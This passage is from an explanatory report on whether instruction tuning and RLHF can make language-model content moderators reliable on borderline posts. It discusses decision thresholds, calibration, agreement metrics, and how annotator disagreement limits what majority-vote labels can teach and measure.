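# Whether instruction tuning and RLHF can make language-model moderators reliable on borderline content

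## What a language-model moderator does, and what "borderline" and "reliable" mean

Content moderation means checking what people post on a platform, or send to and receive from an AI system, against written rules, and acting on whatever breaks them. For most of Facebook's history, people did this manually, starting from users' reports. In *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Mark Zuckerberg (2018) wrote that the company had about 30,000 enforcement staff, who reviewed more than two million items a day and, for some types of content, decided wrongly in more than one case out of ten.

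Platforms have long run software beside these reviewers, mostly small classifiers that learn a single category, such as nudity, from labelled examples. Such a classifier never receives the rule itself, so a new rule requires new labels and new training. A language model can take the rule as text. *Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023) describes a process in which policy experts write a rule and label a few examples, GPT-4 labels the same examples from the rule alone, and the experts study the mismatches and rewrite the rule. OpenAI estimated that this cut the time for a policy change from months to hours.

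In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) judged general-purpose models too slow and too expensive for live moderation. That objection is now much weaker. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) tested a commercial model that answered ten yes-or-no questions about a comment in roughly a tenth of a second, for $0.000025. The harder question is how good the verdicts are on difficult posts. People discussing it mostly use the words "borderline" and "reliable", each of which has several senses.

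### From a post to an action

A moderator model is a language model that takes content and a policy and returns a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) at Meta build the prompt from an instruction, the policy and the content. The instruction describes the task and the form of the answer. The content can come with context, and the Meta template has room for the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model writes out some reasoning and then a label, either violation or no violation. The software also records the probability that the model assigns to "violation".

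A moderation policy can be very long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words in Bluesky's policy, 9,400 in X's, 10,600 in TikTok's and 26,300 in Meta's. They divide a policy into labels (what counts as a violation), rationale, and enforcement details, including exceptions.

A policy for a model also has to spell out what a human reviewer might take for granted. Willner and Chakrabarti's sample hate-speech policy lists both protected characteristics, such as race, caste and disability, and unprotected ones, such as profession, hobby and political party. It excludes reclaimed slurs from its definition of a slur. For each category, it describes similar content that falls outside the category before describing the content that falls inside.

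Some models are now built specifically for moderation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights anyone can download, takes a developer's written policy and returns a label with an explanation. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, caution that a policy in a prompt cannot fully govern what a model does. Two models given the same policy and post can return different verdicts, partly because they were trained differently.

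A probability is not yet a decision. The platform chooses a threshold, and the system flags every post whose probability of violation reaches it. Liu and colleagues set theirs on a validation set, a batch of labelled posts that they keep out of training, so that the system meets a target for errors or for cost. Yadav works from the costs directly. Let p be the probability that a post violates the policy. Leaving the post up then costs, on average, p times the cost of a missed violation. Removing it costs (1 − p) times the cost of a wrongful removal. Removal becomes the cheaper choice once

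p > cost of wrongful removal / (cost of wrongful removal + cost of missed violation).

If a missed violation is five times as bad as a wrongful removal, the threshold is 1/6, or about 0.17, and the system takes down many posts that are probably fine. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. No training method determines how bad each error is. That is a judgement about speech and harm, and the same model becomes stricter or laxer when the platform changes it. These thresholds are right only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about eight in ten of the posts it scores at 0.8 should turn out to be violations.

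### Three ways of training the model

Every moderator model starts as a general language model, which has learned to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Instruction tuning is supervised training on examples that pair an instruction and an input with the desired answer. It makes the model more likely to give that answer. For moderation, the input is a policy and a post, and the desired answer is a label, sometimes with a written explanation. These are usually hard labels, meaning one final verdict per post, often the majority vote of a few annotators.

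In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores new answers by predicting which ones people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well. People usually compare an assistant's replies on general qualities, such as whether they are helpful or harmful, and need not consider any platform's policy. RLHF can therefore affect how a model moderates even if nobody trained it to moderate.

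Reinforcement learning can use stored labels instead of preferences. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program compares each verdict with the stored label, and training makes the matching answers more likely. Liu and colleagues trained moderators this way and added rewards for the format, length and quality of the reasoning. Engineers call rewards for matching the label "verifiable rewards" because a program can check the match. Such a check can establish that a mathematical answer is correct, but in moderation it establishes only that the model agrees with the stored label, which may itself come from a two-to-one vote.

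### Counting the errors

Most results on moderator models are reported as a few summary figures, all calculated from a table of four counts. The counts here are invented and cover 1,000 posts, 100 of which break the policy according to a reference label.

| | Reference: violates | Reference: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the post | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Model lets it stand | 20 | 860 | 880 |
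| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged posts that are violations, which here is 80 of 120, or 0.67. Recall is the share of violating posts that the model flags, which is 80 of 100, or 0.80. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 0.73 in this case, and it is low if either one is low. The 40 permitted posts in the top row are cases of over-flagging.

Plain agreement looks much better, with the model and the reference giving the same label to 940 posts out of 1,000. But a model that never flagged anything would agree on 900, because most posts are harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far actual agreement exceeds what two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging. In the table, chance agreement is 0.12 × 0.10 for joint flags plus 0.88 × 0.90 for joint passes, or 0.804. Kappa is then (0.94 − 0.804)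 / (1 − 0.804), or 0.69. The model that never flags gets a kappa of zero. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the idea to more than two raters. No single kappa value marks good enough agreement, since kappa also depends on the number of categories and how common each one is.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on the mix of posts being tested. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand to build a test set, ModerationBench. In a random thousand, 2.7% broke the policy. On these posts, Google's Gemini 3.5, with the full policy in its prompt, had a precision of 0.55, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.60. Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12, so it made no false flags but missed nearly nine violations in ten. Another thousand were posts that Bluesky had left alone but that most resembled posts it had acted on. Of these, 34.6% broke the policy,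 and Gemini's precision rose to 0.80, its recall to 0.87 and its F1 to 0.83.

Gemini wrongly flagged a larger share of permitted posts among the lookalikes (about 75 of 654, or 11%) than among the random posts (about 15 of 973, or 1.5%). Its precision was still higher on the lookalikes because they contained so many more real violations.

### Three senses of "borderline"

The best-known sense of "borderline" comes from Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that the closer content comes to the line between allowed and forbidden, the more people engage with it on average, even when they say afterwards that they dislike it. The company saw this pattern wherever it drew the line, so moving the line would not remove the incentive to post such content. Facebook would instead train AI systems to detect "borderline content" and show it to fewer people. His examples were suggestive photographs that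 stop short of nudity and offensive posts that fall outside the definition of hate speech. The July 2025 version of Meta's *Types of Content We Demote* still uses the word this way, for content that does not violate the rules but may get close, such as profanity or gory images.

Borderline content in Facebook's sense is permitted by definition, so before calling a post borderline, a moderator must decide that it breaks no rule, which is often the point in doubt. The wider term "near-line" is more useful for judging models. A near-line post closely resembles violating content, whether or not it breaks a rule. The Bluesky lookalikes are near-line posts, and about a third of them broke the policy. People don't necessarily disagree about near-line posts. Two annotators working separately reached a kappa of 0.81 across all of ModerationBench, though that figure includes easy posts.

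Researchers who study annotation instead tend to call a post borderline when people with the same instructions choose different labels for it. Such split-vote posts are common. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reports that in the first round of labelling, annotators were unanimous about toxicity on only 66% of samples, reached a majority on 32%, and each chose a different label on the remaining 2%. A dataset can preserve such splits as soft labels, which record the share of annotators who chose each option. Civil Comments, the collection that Yadav used, gives the fraction of raters who called each comment toxic. A majority vote would give comments with fractions of 0.55 and 1.0 the same hard label.

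Finally, engineers may call a post borderline when the model's verdict is uncertain, either because its probability is near the middle of the scale or because it changes from run to run. A post can easily be borderline in one of these three senses but not the others. For example, a platform's rule might be to remove attacks on people for their nationality, ethnicity or religion, but allow posts that report or condemn such attacks. The posts, votes and probabilities below are invented.

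| Post | Resembles removed posts? | Votes to remove, out of ten | Model's probability of violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A man on the 14 bus called my mum vermin and told her to go home. Nobody said a word." | Yes | 0 | 0.03 |
| "Lovely wedding. The groom's lot are Ruritanian, so guess who paid for the bar." | No | 5 | 0.04 |
| "Haud yer wheesht, ya muckle neep." | No | 0 | 0.48 |

The bus post shares vocabulary with posts that the platform removes, but its writer is plainly reporting an attack. All ten annotators would keep it, and the model also classifies it as acceptable with high confidence. The wedding post contains no slur or threat and looks like ordinary chat. Half the annotators read it as a harmless joke and half as a national stereotype, while the model gives it a probability close to zero. The last post is Scots for "be quiet, you great turnip". Annotators who know Scots see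 no problem with it, since the insult doesn't target a nationality. But a model trained on little Scots gives it a probability near 0.5, which is above the 0.17 threshold, so the system would remove it.

A test made of posts like the one about the bus would measure whether a model has learned the exception for reporting. It would not measure how the model handles the wedding joke, because annotators don't agree on that label. The mismatch between human and model uncertainty also appears in real data. Across 142,658 comments, Yadav found almost no correlation (−0.04) between one cheap general model's uncertainty and human disagreement, although the uncertainty of specialist toxicity classifiers did track it. One sarcastic comment thanked its target for demonstrating the lack of a functioning brain. The model put the probability of toxicity at 0.96, while 59% of the raters called it toxic.

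### Why a case is hard

A split vote does not show why people disagreed. People could disagree about the wedding joke for at least three reasons, and each calls for a different response.

Context may be missing. The writer may be the groom's Ruritanian cousin, teasing his own family, and annotators who knew that would all let the post stand. In the speech study, annotators could not settle a Spanish sample because they did not know whom or what the speaker meant by "monstruo" (monster). *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) describes how people who lack context fill it in themselves, in different ways. It also cites research in which raters changed their judgement of most comments after seeing more of the background. The remedy is to put more context into the prompt, as Meta does with account details, because further training on the text alone cannot recover a fact that the text does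 not contain.

The rule may be vague. The invented policy, for example, forbids "attacks" without saying whether a stereotype counts as one. Willner and Chakrabarti report that when a hate-speech policy doesn't list the groups it protects, models tend to neglect some, such as gender, or add unintended ones, such as hobbyists. Adding a sentence to the policy can settle such a case. OpenAI relied on this in its 2023 procedure, where experts used mismatches between GPT-4's labels and their own to find ambiguous definitions.

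Annotators may also disagree because they hold different values. Suppose they all know that the writer is a stranger to the family, and that the policy now forbids "demeaning stereotypes". Some will still think that a joke about a nation being stingy demeans people, and others will think it is too mild to matter. A longer definition may only shift the disagreement to another word. The platform then has to choose whose judgement to enforce, because neither more context nor clearer drafting settles the disagreement.

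Carelessness is a fourth possibility, so not every split reflects a clash of values. In *Knowing When to Escalate*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) list unclear policies, missing context, poor items and annotator noise alongside legitimate differences of value, and argue that we can't tell which is at work from a model's outputs alone. In 2018 Zuckerberg said that the vast majority of Facebook's moderation mistakes were errors in applying the finer points of its policies, and that few came from disagreement about what the policies should be. He was describing his own company's errors across all kinds of content, and the proportions may well be different for split-vote posts.

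### Four senses of "reliable"

"Reliable" can mean that a moderator model matches a reference label, gives the same answer each time it sees the same case, agrees with people as often as people agree with each other, or hands over the cases it should not decide. A good result in one sense does not show that the model is reliable in any other.

Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech under twelve task designs, three times each. The designs used the same definitions and varied only whether the model labelled the two categories together or separately, whether the tweets came singly or in batches of six, and whether the prompt asked for a confidence score. The median kappa was 0.91 between repeated runs of the same model and design, 0.76 between designs, and 0.54 against the majority label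 of human annotators. All seven models showed the same order. The share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and the design.

"Reliable" most often means that the moderator's output matches a reference label. Precision, recall and F1 measure this agreement, and instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on labels train for it directly. Its value depends on where the labels come from, since split votes among annotators limit the score any model can reach.

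Giving the same answer to the same case matters in itself, because two users who post the same joke should be treated the same way. But consistency is easy to achieve, since a model that let every post stand would be perfectly consistent. Consistency can even accompany error. In the medical case study of *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), the models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores. The 0.76 between designs also shows that "the same case" needs careful definition, since a tweet can get a different label merely because it was presented with five others. People's labels also vary with the design of the task, but less. When Reiter and colleagues compared five versions of a human labelling task with the six model designs that asked for no confidence score, the estimated share of violating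 tweets varied 1.4 times as much for the models on offensive language and 1.9 times as much on hate speech.

A more demanding standard, and a fairer one where people differ, is that the model should agree with people as well as they agree with each other. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn, with some allowance for the model's lower cost. Researchers may replace the annotators if the model does as well as at least half of them. The method requires the same people to label every item, which is seldom the case in large datasets. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It takes three human labels for each item and replaces one with the model's label. The model passes if this raises disagreement among the three labels by no more than about a tenth, with allowance for sampling error.

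They tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset with a standard step-by-step prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. No model passed on Measuring Hate Speech, a collection of social-media comments that keeps every annotator's rating. The models included Gemini 3.1 Pro and two versions of GPT-5.6, so a lack of general ability is unlikely to explain the failures.

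Passing the test would be limited evidence on contested material. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of annotators who held different views, a model that followed the larger group often passed. The test also permits a greater loss of agreement as human agreement falls, and a model that gave random labels began to pass once human agreement dropped below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, which excludes the most divided datasets.

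The remaining sense of "reliable" concerns deferral, which means sending a case to a human instead of letting the model decide it. A model that makes many errors could still be safe to use if it reliably sent humans the cases it would get wrong. Yadav models this by adding human review as a third action. If a missed violation counts as a loss of 5, a wrongful removal as 1 and a human review as 0.5, then leaving up a post that has probability p of being a violation has an expected loss of 5p, and removing it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Review therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.1 and 0.5.

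The scheme needs calibrated probabilities, which the model in that study did not produce. On comments it gave a 0.97 probability of toxicity, an average of only 49% of raters saw any. Even perfect calibration to the majority label would serve only one purpose of deferral, avoiding serious mistakes. A platform might also want human reviewers to see posts that people disagree about. With the costs above and the invented probabilities in the earlier table, the turnip would go to a human reviewer, and the wedding joke would stay up without review.

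## How annotator disagreement limits what a label can teach

In the invented example of the Ruritanian wedding, half the annotators would remove the joke and half would keep it. A training set usually still gives such a post a single hard label, and that label depends heavily on which few annotators voted.

Training labels are majority votes of a few people, so when the vote on a post is split, its label is partly chance. The argument against relying on such labels is that this chance affects both what a model learns from them and how it scores on a test made of them. The claim about scores is much firmer than the claim about learning.

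### A panel of five

Suppose that 60% of the people who might label a post would call it violating, and a platform draws five of them at random. "Violating" wins if at least three of the five choose it, which happens with probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683.

The three terms cover votes of 3–2, 4–1 and 5–0, so the panel returns "violating" about 68% of the time and "permitted" about 32% of the time. A second panel drawn the same way agrees with the first with probability 0.683² + 0.317², or 57%. The two panels would differ 43% of the time even if every annotator read the post attentively and never changed their mind.

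A moderator model that has to match the panel's label does best by always answering "violating", which is right 68% of the time. No moderator can expect to do better, because it can't tell from the post which five people the platform drew. This limit rises quickly as annotators agree more.

| People who would call the post violating | Best possible match with a five-person panel | Two such panels agree |
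|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 57% |
| 70% | 84% | 73% |
| 80% | 94% | 89% |
| 90% | 99% | 98% |

Larger panels also help. If 60% of annotators would label a post "violating", the majority of a 25-person panel will choose that label about 85% of the time, and the majority of a 101-person panel about 98% of the time. Few platforms could afford panels that large for every training example, and no panel size would help on an evenly divided post.

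Developers see only the annotators' votes, not how the whole population would divide. If the population would split 60–40 on a post and a panel of five splits 3–2, the chance that the panel's majority matches the population's is 60%, because two pairs of opposing votes cancel out. The same holds for a 2–1 vote. A one-vote majority is therefore no better evidence of what most people think than one person's answer. Unanimity can also mislead, because three annotators will all agree on a 60–40 post 28% of the time.

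Narrow votes are common in datasets that researchers build to include hard cases. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five judgements on each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the US elections and Black Lives Matter. The annotators split 3–2 on 28% of them. The researchers had picked many of the tweets because a set of classifiers disagreed on them, and they estimated that annotators would split 3–2 on about 12% of the wider pool of 400,000 tweets.

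### What noisy labels can still teach

A model learns from many posts together. Suppose a training set has 1,000 similar posts, each of which 60% of people would call violating. Five-person panels, deciding by majority vote, will label about 683 of them "violating" and 317 "permitted". Cross-entropy, the usual training objective, penalises the model more when it gives the stored label less probability. The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "violating" a probability of 0.683, the rate at which panels choose that label. If developers train on the separate votes or on soft labels, the average penalty is lowest at 0.60, the true vote share.

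Either way, the model predicts the majority label for all 1,000 posts, even though nearly a third of its training labels differed from the majority. It still scores only 68% against new panel labels. Label noise therefore limits measured accuracy more than it limits what the model can learn.

A model can learn accurate judgments from noisy labels only if it sees many similar posts and the annotators' errors cancel out. But the meaning of a post that splits annotators often depends on an allusion or a relationship between two users that few other posts have in common. Errors that annotators share also don't cancel out. If most of the annotators come from one social group, more votes only teach the model that group's opinion more precisely.

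By the same reasoning, a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, contrary to a common assumption. On the post that 60% of people label violating, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time, while a model that always answers "violating" agrees with a randomly chosen person 60% of the time. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) use simulations to argue the general point in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*.

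Leonardelli and colleagues tested how much a model can learn from tweets whose labels were decided by a 3–2 vote. They trained BERT, a small text model that predates today's chat models, on sets of 900 tweets and measured F1 on a mixed test set. Training on unanimous tweets gave an F1 of 0.746, and training on 3–2 tweets gave 0.639. When they replaced the labels of the 3–2 tweets with random ones, F1 fell to 0.505. The 3–2 labels were therefore informative, but less so per tweet than the unanimous ones. Adding the 3–2 tweets to 1,800 clearer examples slightly lowered F1, from 0.755 to 0.745.

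The level of agreement in the test set mattered more. A model trained on the clearer tweets scored 0.860 on tweets where annotators were unanimous, 0.768 where they split 4–1 and 0.574 where they split 3–2. Leonardelli and colleagues then relabelled part of the test set from OffensEval 2020, a competition in which most entries scored above 0.90. Only about a tenth of the relabelled tweets drew a 3–2 vote, and the average score on those was 0.656.

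There is also some evidence that models learn the vote share without being trained on individual votes. Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model*, trained classifiers on three datasets of offensive and hateful posts, using only one aggregated label per post. During training, the models assigned lower probability to that label when annotators had disagreed, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.45 between the probability and the level of agreement. Similar posts with conflicting labels would produce this pattern, but so would posts that are hard to read.

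It is much harder to say how close a particular classifier has come to its limit, partly because the limit depends on what the classifier has to predict. For the 60% post, the lowest possible error is 40% if the model has to match one randomly chosen annotator and 32% if it has to match the majority vote of a panel of five. If it has to predict the vote share, a model that answers 0.60 makes no error.

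Small panels also hide disagreement. On a post that would split annotators 60–40, three-person panels show an average minority of only 24%, because they are often unanimous by chance. Statistical corrections for this give very different answers. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, applied several to the tweets that Leonardelli and colleagues had collected, on which an off-the-shelf classifier had an error rate of 33%. The most cautious method attributed 41% of that error to disagreement that no model could overcome, and two others attributed 62% and 64%. For a dataset of emotions, the estimates ran from 38% to an impossible 103%. Inoshita concludes that no single estimate can show that a classifier cannot improve further.

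### The line between hateful and offensive

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied where annotator disagreement concentrates and tried three training methods to address it. They used HateXplain, which contains 20,148 social-media posts, each labelled by three crowdworkers as hate speech, offensive or normal. The crowdworkers disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts.

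In the test set, annotators split on 67.9% of the posts labelled offensive, 50.5% of those labelled hate speech and 35.5% of those labelled normal. On 405 of the 950 split posts (42.6%), annotators disagreed only over whether the post was hateful or offensive, and none labelled it normal. A platform that removes hate speech but allows offensive posts would have to make this distinction.

The researchers trained three BERT classifiers. The first learned from majority votes and the second from soft labels, which turned two votes for "hate speech" and one for "offensive" into 0.67 and 0.33. The third had a separate output layer, or "head", for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. Each head learned to predict its annotator's labels, and the classifier averaged the heads' probabilities for each new post.

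| | Majority votes | Soft labels | Per-annotator heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, unanimous posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, split posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, posts split only between hateful and offensive | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, split posts labelled offensive | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive splits | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

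All three had an overall accuracy of about 69%, but each was at least 22 points less accurate on split posts than on unanimous ones. Soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on any kind of split post. The per-annotator heads widened the gap to 28 points. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that better training cannot fix the problem and that it has to be addressed earlier, when people label the data.

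The gap is real, but the test can't show that training failed. All three classifiers had to match the majority label, which on a split post usually comes from a 2–1 vote and so is about as informative as one person's opinion. Even a classifier that knew what most people thought would often fail to match that label. With only two labels and true vote shares spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the best possible accuracy on 2–1 posts would be 69%. HateXplain has three labels and unknown true vote shares, so the real limit could be higher or lower, but some of the fall from 80% to 58% would remain even with a perfect model.

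For the same reason, soft labels could teach a model the right proportions without improving its score on this test. A fairer test would compare the model's probabilities with the votes of a new and much larger panel. The drop in confidence on wrong answers, from 0.71 to 0.50, suggests that training on separate votes had some useful effect. It doesn't establish good calibration, because a model that was less confident about everything would show the same drop.

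The weak result for per-annotator heads may also be due to the system averaging them. As Muhumuza and colleagues themselves point out, averaging merges the opinions that training had kept apart. The heads may have learned minority views that then disappeared in the average.

HateXplain offers a way to check whether the annotators were simply careless, because they also highlighted the words that justified their label. For each pair of annotators on a post split between hateful and offensive, the researchers divided the number of words both had highlighted by the number either had highlighted. Among pairs who chose different labels, this overlap was at least 0.3 in 73.1% of cases and above 0.5 in 58.2%. Some pairs with different labels had highlighted exactly the same words. Average overlap was 0.586 for pairs with different labels and 0.568 for pairs with the same label, a difference well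 within chance.

These figures suggest that annotators read the post with some attention and focused on the same parts. They are less informative about how carefully people chose between the two labels, because in a short post with one slur, almost anyone would highlight the slur, including someone who then picked "hateful" or "offensive" without much thought. The overlap also doesn't show whether annotators disagreed because their values differed or because the definition was vague.

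The study has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They used one dataset and one small model, and did not test a large language model that reads a written policy. Each post received three votes, so one person's misreading can create a split. The dataset records nothing about the annotators' backgrounds, so the researchers couldn't check whether the outvoted annotators had anything in common.

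They suggest replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm from 1 to 5, which they predict would reduce disagreement at the boundary. The evidence from existing scales is mixed. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) examined four moderation datasets with four- or five-point scales. Depending on the dataset, 34% to 63% of posts had no majority rating. A disagreement between 3 and 4 is milder than one between "hateful" and "offensive", but a platform that removes posts rated 4 or above would face the same dispute at that cutoff.

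### Scoring a model against every annotator

Concern that majority labels make a classifier look better than it is predates the current generation of models. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed scoring a classifier against each annotator's own opinion instead of one majority label. They first had to separate people's settled opinions from their slips, using cases where the same person had labelled the same comment twice.

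If a person strays from their settled answer with probability f, two answers from that person differ with probability 2f(1 − f). The main test used a dataset of 1.8 million comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, in which four to ten people rated each comment as toxic or not. Among comments that 55–60% of raters called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives f = 0.176.

Now take a comment that six raters out of ten call toxic. The six include some slips by people who don't really think so, and some people who do think so are among the other four. If t is the share whose settled opinion is "toxic", then

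0.6 = t(1 − f) + (1 − t)f, so t = (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176) = 0.65.

Removing annotators' accidental errors changes a 60–40 split on a comment to 65–35, so most of the disagreement remains. *Consistency is Key (2023)* recommends having the same annotator label the same item twice, to distinguish an annotator's inconsistency from differences of opinion between annotators, and found that language-processing researchers very rarely report such checks.

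Gordon and colleagues then imagined a perfect classifier that always returns the majority label. It would score 1.0 on every metric against ordinary test labels, but its precision was 0.77 and its recall 0.49 against settled individual opinions. About half of the individual judgements of "toxic" were therefore on comments that the majority had called non-toxic. The classifier's ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen toxic case above a randomly chosen non-toxic one, was 0.73.

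The ROC AUC of a real classifier, based on a popular entry in a public competition, fell from 0.973 to 0.726 under the new scoring. Scores barely changed on tasks with less room for opinion. On a task where people choose which meaning of a word a sentence uses, the perfect classifier still had an accuracy of 99.7%.

The competition classifier is long obsolete, but the limit of 0.73 came from the annotators' votes, so any model that has to give one verdict per comment would face it on the same data. The exact limit is uncertain, since a second way of estimating annotators' slips put it at 0.81. In a check on 577 comments that some people had labelled three or more times, the adjustment for slips moved measured accuracy only 27% of the way towards the figure based on each person's most frequent answer.

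The method gives every settled opinion equal weight. This makes sense for predicting how users will react to a decision, but less sense when a written rule plainly decides the case and some annotators have misapplied it.

### Choosing whose votes count

Any verdict on a post that splits annotators will go against some of them, so a developer might at least choose openly whom to follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) presents a system that lets the developer specify a jury, for example six women and six men with a certain mix of political views. The system draws matching annotators from the training data, predicts how each would rate the new comment, and combines the predictions into a verdict. It repeats the draw many times and reports the median verdict, along with how often other juries of the same make-up would have decided differently.

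The researchers predicted individual ratings by combining a text model with methods from film recommendation, which predict a person's taste from their past ratings and those of similar people. They trained the system on 107,620 comments. Five of the dataset's 17,280 annotators had rated each comment for toxicity from 0 to 4. On comments outside the training set, the system's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts one rating for everybody.

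The system also predicted the average rating of actual ten-person panels better than the standard model, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. This qualifies the panel-of-five argument a little. The post alone isn't enough to predict how the chance selection of annotators will shift a panel's rating, but a system that knows who is on the panel can predict part of that shift.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord and Reddit, to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. The share of non-white people in these juries was 2.9 times their share among the dataset's annotators, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications.

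None of this removes the disagreement. The jurors are statistical predictions of people who never saw the comment, and their average error of 0.61 on a five-point scale is large enough to move a rating across a threshold. The method also needs many labels with annotator identities and background details, which HateXplain, for one, lacks. It does record whose judgement the platform chose, whereas under a majority vote, whose judgement counts depends on which annotators were recruited.

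### Who disagrees, and why

The jury experiment also gives a rough idea of how much of the disagreement social groups explain. The standard model, built for the average annotator, was much less accurate for some groups than for others, with an average error of 0.83 points for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. When the researchers let their system use group membership but not individual identity, its overall error fell only from 0.90 to 0.81. Adding individual identity brought it down to 0.61, so less than a third of the improvement came from group membership.

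Demographic categories may partly stand in for experience. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) found in *When the Majority is Wrong* that questions about people's online experiences reduced the need for demographic information when predicting their opinions. Regardless of their demographics, someone who has received abuse may read a threat differently from someone who has not.

Many splits have more ordinary causes. Leonardelli and colleagues read the tweets that split their annotators 3–2 and found pronouns that referred to earlier tweets the annotators couldn't see, outbursts of anger with no clear target, and many rhetorical questions. They had screened out careless workers by hiding a tweet with a known answer in every batch of five, so they attributed most of the remaining disagreement to genuine differences in interpretation.

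Agreement scores can also be low because a category is rare. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), three annotators reached an average Fleiss' kappa across languages of 0.71 on whether tweets were adult content and 0.25 on whether they were scams. Plain percentage agreement was above 97% for both, and the kappa for scams was low partly because there were so few of them.

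Asking annotators for their reasons is expensive, and people often can't accurately explain how they decided. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) therefore tried to infer the reasons from the labels. They used DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. With that many raters, chance in who was chosen has little effect on the results, so the remaining disagreement needs another explanation.

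The researchers described each conversation by factual features, such as "user: asks for advice" or "model: changing the subject". They fitted a short set of rules to each annotator's labels. Each rule predicted an "unsafe" label when certain features appeared together. They did the same with labels from safety experts and looked for rules that appeared only in the annotator's set.

Some annotators misunderstood the task and marked conversations unsafe because the user had written something harmful, when they were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply. Others thought a chatbot behaved unsafely if it changed the subject when it should have refused or corrected the user. A third group objected to follow-up questions on harmful topics. Experts had labelled the examples of all these patterns safe, but the instructions were unclear about how to treat a change of subject or a follow-up question.

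Labels also varied with age and education. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, the chatbot replied with friendly remarks about the wonders of nature. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older annotators were more likely to accept it. In another conversation, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which college-educated annotators labelled unsafe and those with no more than a high-school education labelled safe. For most demographic groups, the method found cases that the group considered harmful but the overall majority did not. Training a model on the majority label would leave those objections out.

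These rules are approximations, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused the differences. When they tested the method on labels from language models, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of the labels, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers also acknowledge that vagueness and differences in values can be hard to separate.

The causes of disagreement have different consequences for training, though. Soft labels would teach a model that many people object to the friendly reply about the flat Earth, which a platform might well want it to learn. They would also teach it the mistake of the annotators who judged the wrong part of the conversation, so preserving disagreement is useful only after someone has removed the misunderstandings. In *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, Plank (2022) criticises the opposite habit of assuming that one true label exists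 and treating variation as noise.

Expert labels avoid some of these problems because experts answer a different question. Crowdworkers often report how a post strikes them, whereas trained moderators should report how the policy applies to it. A model trained on expert labels may therefore look inaccurate on a test built from crowd votes, while one trained on crowd labels may misapply the policy. Which model is better depends on whether the platform wants to predict people's reactions or apply its policy.

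Experts can disagree as well. Gordon and colleagues cite a study of a large Reddit community in which pairs of moderators reached a kappa of only 0.46 and disagreed on 29% of removed posts. The two annotators of ModerationBench, who worked from Bluesky's detailed policy, reached 0.81. The posts and rules were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the policy's wording. But when experts do agree, the small size of a panel matters much less, and a single label can teach the model what the platform has decided, even on posts that would divide its users.

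## Instruction tuning on labelled moderation examples

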